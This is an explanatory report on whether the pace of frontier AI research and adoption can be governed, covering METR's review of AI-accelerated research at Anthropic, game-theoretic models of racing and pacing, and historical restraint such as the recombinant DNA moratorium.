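# Can the pace of AI research and adoption be governed if developers keep building?

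## What the pace of AI means and who sets it

The pace of artificial intelligence (AI) is how fast AI systems become more capable and how fast people adopt them. Governing that pace means deliberately changing either speed through law, agreement, funding or control over what research needs. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. According to the statement, the world lacks those tools today, and competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone.

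Many people who build AI conclude from that competition that nobody can hold the technology back. Others reply that governments and scientists have slowed or redirected technologies before, such as genetic engineering and ozone-depleting chemicals. The two sides are often arguing about different claims, because "nobody can slow AI" may refer to research or to use, and to stopping it permanently or only slowing it down.

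### Research and adoption, stopping and slowing

The pace of research is how fast the best AI systems become more capable. Those systems and the few companies that train them make up the frontier. The pace of adoption is how fast firms and public bodies start using AI systems.

AI research can advance without adoption keeping pace. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). During the fieldwork, the evaluators learned of three models that had finished training between July and October 2026 and that Anthropic had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The frontier had advanced, but outside customers could not adopt these models. Adoption could also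 continue without new models. If no company ever trained another one, hospitals and tax offices would still need years to fit the existing ones into their work.

AI research and adoption overlap inside the AI companies, which use their own systems to do research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. When AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems, researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI).

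Restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology, or to do so later or more slowly than one could. It takes several forms. Stopping ends an activity with no plan to resume it. Pausing halts it for a time, and a moratorium is an agreed or imposed pause in a defined activity. Slowing lowers the rate of work without halting it, and pacing means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Steering changes what people build without changing the speed, for instance by barring one class of system and funding another.

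Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on these distinctions. In a November 2026 essay, described in an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and in the same passage urged the industry to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". His company had just put off the initial training of its newest model by at least six weeks. Anthropic paused one activity to slow a larger one, so whether "pause" or "slow" is the right word depends on how much of the field is being described.

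### Who controls the inputs

Research at the frontier takes money, compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI systems), people and algorithms. Different parties control each.

Investors and the boards of large technology companies supply most of the money, and legislatures supply some for public research. Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record according to WPXI. A small number of chip designers and manufacturers supply the compute, along with the companies that own data centres. Governments can license chip exports, and local authorities and grid operators can refuse a site or a power connection. Researchers choose their employers, within the limits of immigration law and what rival companies will pay.

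Control over algorithms is harder to assign. Whoever finds a better training method has it to themselves only until they publish it, they change jobs, or a competitor finds it independently. Companies therefore guard their methods, which affects how fast others can move. Anthropic blacked out much of METR's assessment before publication. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision partly on commercial grounds and partly because disclosure "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

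How much a limit on any one input would slow research depends on how the inputs combine. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment, offers a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). It treats capability as a function of "effective compute", the product of training compute and the efficiency gains from better algorithms, so the growth rates of the two factors add up. If training compute accounts for between a third and a half of normal growth and stays on its old trend, algorithmic progress must run at 2.5 to 3 times its old speed to double the total growth rate.

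Algorithmic progress needs researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra gives them equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that multiplies inputs after raising each to a fixed power. With equal weights, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so speeding up algorithms by a factor of 2 to 3, a range she widens to allow for uncertainty, takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she puts the present requirement nearer 10. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about 12, in informal polls, but METR regarded those polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

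The weights are assumptions, and different weights would give different numbers. The model still matters for governing pace because a shortage of researchers slows a company less than it used to if AI can do their work. Experiments would still need chips.

### Who decides on adoption

Most decisions about adoption are made outside the AI companies. Customers judge whether a system is worth its price and the trouble of reorganising work around it. Public bodies must follow procurement rules, which may require a tender, a security review or data storage in a particular place. Liability law determines who pays when a system makes a mistake, and an insurer can end a project by refusing to cover the risk. In medicine, law and auditing, professional rules govern whether a practitioner may rely on a machine's output and who must sign for it.

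Any of these can slow adoption without directly slowing research. A regulator that takes two years to approve a diagnostic tool delays its use in hospitals by two years but doesn't delay the developer's next training run. Slower adoption can indirectly affect research because sales help pay for it, but investors can fund a company well ahead of its sales.

### Measuring the two paces

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. A point has no natural meaning, so the index is useful mainly for comparing one period with another. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to past data on four capability metrics and checked how well each curve predicted results held back from the fitting.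 It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four metrics and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months over six years. Growth has been faster since. Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists METR's estimates: 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The length doubled roughly every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6. These rates are uncertain because each is calculated from only two models, and the estimate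 for Opus 4.6 was double that of a model released two months earlier. The estimates also mostly cover programming work, and an employer cannot leave a system unsupervised if it fails half the time.

The US Census Bureau measures adoption by asking firms whether they use AI. About 18% said they did in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. A firm that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI, so the share could stay flat while use deepened. Over those eight months, a task length that doubles every four months would have quadrupled. The scales differ (a share of firms cannot pass 100%), but these numbers are no evidence that adoption keeps pace with research.

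Doubling times also show why a change of pace can matter even if development never stops. A task length that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, while one that doubles every eight months grows 8-fold. Starting from 12 hours, the faster pace leads to tasks of 768 hours, about 19 working weeks, and the slower pace to tasks of 96 hours, about two and a half working weeks. A six-month halt followed by a return to doubling every four months leads to a task length between the two.

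| Path | Growth in task length after 24 months | Months until 64-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 64-fold | 24 |
| Six-month halt, then doubling every 4 months | about 23-fold | 30 |
| Doubling every 8 months | 8-fold | 48 |

The halt causes a single six-month delay that does not grow over time. The lower speed adds to the delay with every doubling. Both rows assume that developers do not use the slack to prepare a faster restart, though they well might.

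### METR's review of Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at one company's research pace comes from METR's stay at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR saw internal benchmark scores and training compute data, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. According to a passage quoted in The Indian Express, scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index have climbed about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training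 compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It saw no bottleneck likely to block further progress within twelve months, though Infobae notes that its view of the bottlenecks had shifted several times during the work.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic, in METR's words, "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The remaining benchmark scores are also consistent with lower estimates. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which might mean that Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4, by treating one model, Mythos, as a single jump from an unusually large training run. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*,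 presents Ord's objection and a reply from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who points out that METR based its conclusion mainly on the redacted material. That may be so, but readers then have to trust METR, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports critics' doubts about an evaluator that depends on a company's cooperation for its access.

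Anthropic had been more cautious in its published account. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. A public report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling attributable to AI, and the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model that month gave a speed-up of at least a factor of 1.5, according to the commentator thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

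The two accounts are closer than they look. METR counted newer, unreleased models, which raised its estimate. Attribution also matters. If AI causes 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone accounts for a rise to about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR still judged that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", so it did not attribute the whole difference to definitions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in its latest stock market filing that it has crossed the threshold.

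### Two claims and five questions

The claim that nobody can govern the pace of AI has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, no means of control, such as money, law, treaties, restrictions on inputs or professional norms, can change the pace. In the weak form, none can stop development for good. Amodei appears to accept something close to the weak claim and to reject the strong one, which is consistent. One well-documented slowdown is enough to refute the strong claim for the technology concerned, but no past case can settle the weak claim, because a restraint that has held for fifty years may still fail.

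Five questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a scientists' moratorium and an arms treaty.

1. Who restrained whom? Researchers who bind themselves face different temptations from companies that a state binds.
2. By what lever?
3. For how long did the restraint hold?
4. What was the measured effect on pace? The answer requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the restraint. For AI the instruments are still coarse. When an evaluator with eleven weeks of inside access can place a company's speed-up only somewhere between 1.3 and 3, a rule that trimmed its pace by a tenth would leave no visible trace.
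5. What did rivals do meanwhile? Restrained work may move to another country, company or source of money. Such displacement can cancel the effect on the field as a whole, even where the party under restraint slowed down a great deal.

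## The argument that nobody can afford to slow down

When one company or country holds back, others may do the work instead. Most of the case against governing the pace of AI research rests on that possibility. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Advanced AI is very valuable to whoever has it.
2. Several companies and countries can build it.
3. Whichever of them stops loses ground to those that continue.
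4. The world is no safer afterwards, because the others build the same systems anyway.
5. So nobody stops.

A selfish company has a reason to keep building if stopping would put it behind its rivals. A conscientious company might accept falling behind to prevent a disaster, so the argument also needs the claim that its stopping would not make the world safer. Both claims are about an actor that stops alone. To rule out everyone stopping together, the argument must also include the claim that rivals cannot reach an agreement or cannot trust each other to keep one. Both original claims are also weaker if a company slows down instead of stopping, since it then falls less far behind.

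### Three versions of the argument

In the determinist version of the argument, technology advances whatever anyone decides, because people want what it offers. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an essay against this view, quotes the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation of research to fail "because everyone (politicians, voters, lobbyists, business, etc.) likes scientific research". This version doesn't depend on competition between rivals, because even a single world government would face the same public demand.

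*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of competition. It lists five conditions that together trap rational actors: many independent players, choices that harm others, payoffs that favour racing whatever the others do, an outcome everyone would prefer to the race, and no easy way to enforce an agreement. Dasdan holds that AI meets all five and that coordination "faces overwhelming structural barriers", higher ones than for nuclear weapons, partly because outsiders cannot verify restraint and entry is cheap. The claim about cheap entry fits poorly with the fact that only a few very rich companies are at the frontier. But the argument depends mostly on the condition that racing is the better choice whatever the others do, and accepting that condition nearly amounts to accepting the conclusion.

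In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) give the commercial version of the argument, that a company that pauses alone risks wasting years of effort and falling behind the leaders "while the world is no safer". Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate by The Information cited in the paper, and many of those commitments run for years. "That capital bets on speed," Rosenbacke and colleagues write. They still ask every laboratory to name the people with the power to stop its work. Others rely on the argument more heavily. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) count the investor Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen among those who have argued that if one firm slows down, a rival will press ahead.

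When the argument is about states, the rival is usually China. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a one-sided US moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced over $53 billion in investments on the way to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field). Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quote the warning to dispute it in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*.

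Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. Only the first reason concerns rivals. The other two support "undesirable" but have no bearing on whether the main developers could pause together. He adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This is a striking promise from someone who thinks stopping is infeasible, because it implies that a company facing enough danger would stop even if its rivals kept building.

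The remedy depends on the version of the argument. A government can bind every company on its territory, so competition between American companies does not by itself prevent the United States from slowing them all. The United States cannot bind China, so slowing China would take an agreement or some kind of pressure. If determinism were true, none of these remedies would help.

### A race between two companies

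Suppose two companies each choose between slowing and racing. If both slow, each gains 3. If one races while the other slows, the racer gains 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gains 1. With these numbers, each company gains more by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other slows, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and gain 1 each, although each would have gained 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

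Nothing in those payoffs represents danger. Suppose now that any racing, whether by one company or by both, costs each of them an expected loss L, meaning the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do to them. The payoffs to a company become:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | −L |
| Company races | 4 − L | 1 − L |

If the rival slows, slowing yields 3 and racing yields 4 − L, so slowing is better once L exceeds 1. If the rival races, racing is still better by 1, however large L becomes. With L above 1, the game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which both sides slow or both race. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to slow if it is confident that the other will.

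Slowing has the higher expected payoff for a company when the chance that its rival also slows is greater than 1/L. If L is 1.25, the company needs to be more than 80% sure that its rival will slow. If L is 2, the threshold is 50%, and if L is 5, it is 20%. A company needs less trust in its rival when the technology seems more dangerous, so evidence of danger and verification (the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement) can partly substitute for each other.

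This argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a second racer adds no danger beyond what the first has already created. This is the numerical form of the claim that the world is no safer if others continue. If the second racer added a further expected loss of more than 1 to each side, each company would do best to slow down even if its rival raced, and neither would need to trust the other. The second assumption is that the companies agree about L. A company that puts the loss at 0.5 will race whatever its rival does, and a cautious rival that knows this will race as well. One optimistic company is therefore enough to restart the race, even if everyone is honest and every agreement is easy to check.

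Grace builds a similar game in which a player gives up one unit to build AI, a lone builder takes ten units from the other player, and a disaster destroys ten units for each player. At a 50% chance of disaster, the best policy is to copy the other player. Her payoffs imply that building is always the better choice when the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never the better choice when it is above 90%. She stresses that she made up the numbers. She argues that whether AI development is an arms race depends on how dangerous AI is, and that people tend to assume the answer.

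### Close rivals and careless ones

Formal models replace these invented payoffs with assumptions about how racers behave, but their numbers are still not forecasts. The best-known early model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

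If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where μ is how much skill counts and e is the enmity between teams. If that figure is above 1, they all choose complete safety. When μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With two teams, halving the enmity removes the risk. A higher μ also helps, because skill then counts for more and skimping on safety gains a team less.

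Surprisingly, teams can face more risk when they all know each other's capabilities. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, with safety equal to the lead divided by e, so a narrow lead means few precautions. For the same two teams, the risk rises from 50% to 67%.

The teams in this model choose how careful to be but have no option to wait, so somebody always builds the AI. The model supports the view that close and hostile competition is dangerous, but it cannot be used to test whether competitors would slow down, because it assumes they can't.

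### When profit-seeking companies slow by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia University, do let competitors slow down in their model. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, both firms face a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

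What the firms do depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), they race. This is the profit growth that both give up by keeping to the speed of safety together, and if the danger is smaller than that, joint pacing doesn't pay.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable. Each firm matches what it expects of the other, as in the assurance game.
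- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not. This is the growth that a firm gives up by pacing alone, so the danger is now large enough for a leader to gain from slowing for a while even against a rival that never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at nine-tenths of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes companies more willing to slow down, because they lose less by waiting for it.

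In the middle range, the two outcomes can be very close. In one worked case, a leader that races at once earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it earns if it eases off while its rival keeps racing. If it had expected the rival to slow down after catching up, it would have done better by waiting. This holds only early on, however, because firms that have already gone far beyond what safety knowledge can handle keep racing. A pause long enough for safety to catch up would cost them too much and leave them exposed to the danger in the meantime.

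Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm can use the delay to build a lead before anyone responds, so in the middle range pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Such delays do occur, since METR learned of three finished models that Anthropic had not released. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing external evaluators inside the companies would help by shortening the delay.

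This finding appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' result because the models differ in how racers can use information. Teams that choose only once can use it only to work out how much safety they can give up. When firms choose repeatedly, they can use it to catch a rival that breaks an agreement, and the prospect of a renewed race gives both a reason to comply. Frontier developers make new decisions every few months, so their situation seems closer to the second model.

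The model assumes that both firms know how large the hazard is and agree about it, which real developers do not. But it also assumes that firms care about disaster only as a loss of profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down more readily if they gave any weight to harm outside the company. For the general argument, the important finding is that self-interest leads firms to race only when the danger is low or the people in charge think it is.

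### One company's restraint and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model of three laboratories to estimate how much safer the world becomes if one slows down and the others do not. Each laboratory divides its compute between customers, safety research and capability research. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed, with half of all compute going to capability research, this period lasts 18 months.

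The headline risk of 75% is an input to the model. Gan takes it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusts the strength of the competition until racing laboratories choose the 50% research share he assumes. He uses the model to calculate how the risk changes under other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Probability of catastrophe in the model |
|---|---|
| All three race, 5% of compute on safety | 75.0% (assumed) |
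| All three race, 25% of compute on safety | 53.6% |
| One slows to the common pace, two race | 57% |
| Common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 47% |
| Common rule, 5% of compute on safety | 5.8% |
| Common rule, 25% of compute on safety | 4.1% |

Requiring every laboratory to do more safety work helps less than one might hope, because the laboratories respond by racing faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute. A common rule on speed helps far more, even if safety's share stays at 5%.

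In this model, a single laboratory's restraint makes the world safer even if others continue, but not by much. The two rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. But when the commercial prize is small compared with what each laboratory keeps anyway, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

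Gan explains the gap between racing and coordination by asking how much a month of delay must reduce danger before a laboratory accepts it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period, which comes to 1.39 at full speed. Laboratories under a common rule accept a month's delay if it lowers that total by 0.0025, enough to make up for waiting. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 0.083, or 33 times as much, because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates and fears losing the prize. Without the contest for the prize, the risk falls to 12%. If the contest remains but each laboratory counts all of the danger from its own research, the risk falls only to 33%.

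Publishing every finding immediately and in full would remove both problems, since nobody could get ahead. But companies guard their methods, and Gan's model does not include foreign rivals, who would also read whatever was published.

The low figures depend on something closer to a halt in capability research than to a modest slowdown. Under the common rule, laboratories spend 0.06% of their compute on capability research, and the period stretches from 18 months to 69. Milder restraint has much less effect because compute keeps growing. Halving the research share delays arrival only from 18 months to about 22.

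The results also depend on the assumed level of danger. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. Below about 11.8%, the calibration fails because no level of competition makes laboratories choose the assumed research share. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, although Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than such general estimates. The comparison between lone restraint and a common rule is still useful to a reader who finds 75% implausible, but the percentages are not reliable estimates for real companies.

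### Two states and a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues apply the same kind of reasoning to two states that could each ban the development of superintelligence. A state either pauses, with no risk of catastrophe, or races, with a 15% risk. Its choice depends on the capability gap between the two states, the winner's advantage, uncertainty about whether anyone can build the technology, and the harm from losing control of it, which may be greater than anything a state could win.

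Four situations result. If the potential harm looks great enough, both states pause without needing to trust each other. If it looks small compared with the fear of losing, both race, most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, the states face an assurance game, in which both would rather pause together than race together but each fears being the only one to pause. In the fourth situation, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

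That last case contradicts the claim that nobody pauses, but the leader's pause doesn't stop the race. The model also treats a pause as a handicap on capability rather than a complete halt, so a paused state can still win. A government that expected a pause to end its chance of winning would need a stronger reason to accept one.

Roussel and colleagues argue in their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, that a moratorium is becoming more realistic because people see the danger as greater than they used to. They cite open letters and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But governments make the choices in the model, and polls of the public are weak evidence of what governments believe. Two of the contributors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Roussel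 and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

### Technologies that people held back

The models show that a race is not logically necessary. Grace thinks that, historically, people facing real money and real rivals have often held back. Her examples are clearly valuable technologies that moved much more slowly than they could have for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and much of medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

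Grace also objects to treating any pressure above zero as if it were unlimited. People count a temporary delay as no delay, and they call a rule worthless if it would miss some projects. Restraint doesn't always need a treaty, either. Countries with different cultures have arrived at similar limits on human cloning without an explicit agreement, even though Grace thinks genetic technologies could have made them more competitive. She points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in a good position to propose that both slow down.

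Her essay also challenges the claim that a developer achieves nothing by slowing down alone. In one of her models, a developer that puts everything into safety gives up any chance of finishing first, but half of its safety work benefits a rival that is racing. With her numbers, including a 7% chance that an unsafe system causes doom, the developer should still go as slowly as possible. This result depends on the rival using the developer's safety research, which is uncertain. If the rival does use it, slowing down makes the world safer even though the race continues.

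*Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, collects possible cases of restraint from a much wider range of fields. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The Soviet Union dropped an early computer network, the United States gave up several space-based missile defences, and most states that considered nuclear weapons did not end up with them. Maas notes that many people at the time had thought some of these technologies were inevitable.

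A long list of such cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cases differ in kind and some involve no restraint at all. Maas includes the flying shuttle, a simple improvement to the loom that nobody introduced until 1733, after five thousand years of weaving. Grace similarly cites penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases are good evidence against determinism, since valuable inventions evidently do not appear just because they are possible. But because nobody decided to delay these inventions, they don't show a government how to slow a technology.

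Other technologies may have been unprofitable or may not have worked. One of Maas's examples, the nuclear-powered aircraft, was abandoned because of cost as well as risk. Another was a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and it is hard to see what a state would have gained from it. Maas accepts that some of the people who stopped appear to have thought the technology unviable, too expensive or redundant. But he warns against assuming this motive in every case, because a project abandoned out of caution can look in hindsight like one that was never going to work. He finds a few cases in which people do seem to have stopped because of fear of the risks, treaty commitments or public pressure.

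Selection bias is the harder problem, because both lists start from technologies that people held back and so can't show how often attempts at restraint succeed. Maas argues that the bias makes restraint look rarer than it was, since people remember the weapons that states built better than the ones they planned but never built. That is plausible, but people also tend to forget attempts to delay a technology once it is in general use, while a moratorium that held becomes a standard example. Nobody can say which bias is larger without a count of all the attempts.

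The strongest evidence against the inevitability argument therefore comes from cases where the technology worked, somebody wanted it, and a rival could have built it. The sawmills meet at least the first two conditions. Human cloning arguably meets all three, although a state would wait decades for any advantage from it.

Maas doubts that AI resembles the easier cases. He observes that restraint was easier when a technology took years to develop with no profitable product along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. Polls suggest that public dislike of AI may be growing. But AI fits the other two conditions much less well, because several competing companies develop it and sell each model while they work on the next.

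## Moratoria declared by researchers on recombinant DNA and edited embryos

In 1974, a group of American biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that several laboratories wanted to do and any of them could have done first. No law backed the request. Scientists in other fields have since made similar requests, with mixed results.

### From one cancelled experiment to a worldwide halt

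Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined together from different organisms. Bacteria that carry it copy it as they multiply. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) traces the controversy to a plan by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and his student Janet Mertz. They wanted to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Mertz dropped the project, and Berg postponed the experiment indefinitely.

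By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had a much easier method that used plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. Other laboratories could now do the experiment Berg had given up. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists who requested plasmids were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment, so a halt would stop work they were already planning.

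Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science* with eleven signatures, asked researchers throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- Type 1: making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have.
- Type 2: joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

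The letter asked only for careful thought before experiments with other animal DNA. The signatories admitted that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated, and that the halt might mean losing worthwhile research. They wanted the halt to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and had settled some of the open questions, and they proposed an international meeting in early 1975 to do so.

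The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists came, some 60 of them from twelve countries outside the United States. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes three days of technical argument and a final morning when the organisers pushed their statement through by a show of hands just before lunch. Four or five people voted against it. Two of them, Cohen and James Watson, had signed the letter that started the halt, and Watson had already called for the halt to end without the strict categories one working group wanted.

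*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work proceed behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. Some barriers were physical, such as sealed cabinets and air locks, and others were biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Protection was to be strictest at the start and change as knowledge improved. Three kinds of experiment stayed off limits: cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

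The halt had lasted seven months. The day after the conference, a committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### Guidelines, a city's own halt, and relaxation

The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, which were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the abstract of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains the two scales they used. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, with air locks and showers on the way out. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. At EK2, on average only one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive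 outside the laboratory. At EK3, researchers had to confirm that such strains were safe by feeding them to animals.

Some people living near the laboratories thought this was not enough. Harvard University planned a special facility for the research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that a review board heard 75 hours of testimony and unanimously concluded that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council made almost all of the board's recommendations law in February 1977. By then the moratorium had lasted seven months, according to The Economist's *One city’s concern*.

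Cambridge's halt applied only to laboratories in the city. In January 1977, while it was still in force, a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) began cloning the rat insulin gene.

The national restrictions lasted much longer than the halt. Fredrickson, who had issued the 1976 guidelines as director of the NIH, dates their first substantial relaxation to the end of 1978. By then, specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. Biologists had also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so a stray animal gene was less likely to have any effect in a bacterium. Researchers had worked under some form of special restraint for about four and a half years, from the letter to the relaxation.

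### How well scientists kept the halt

Berg (2004) states in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that "the moratorium was universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine uses almost the same words. Neither cites an audit, and nobody was inspecting laboratories in 1974. Berg had also organised the moratorium, so he was not a neutral witness.

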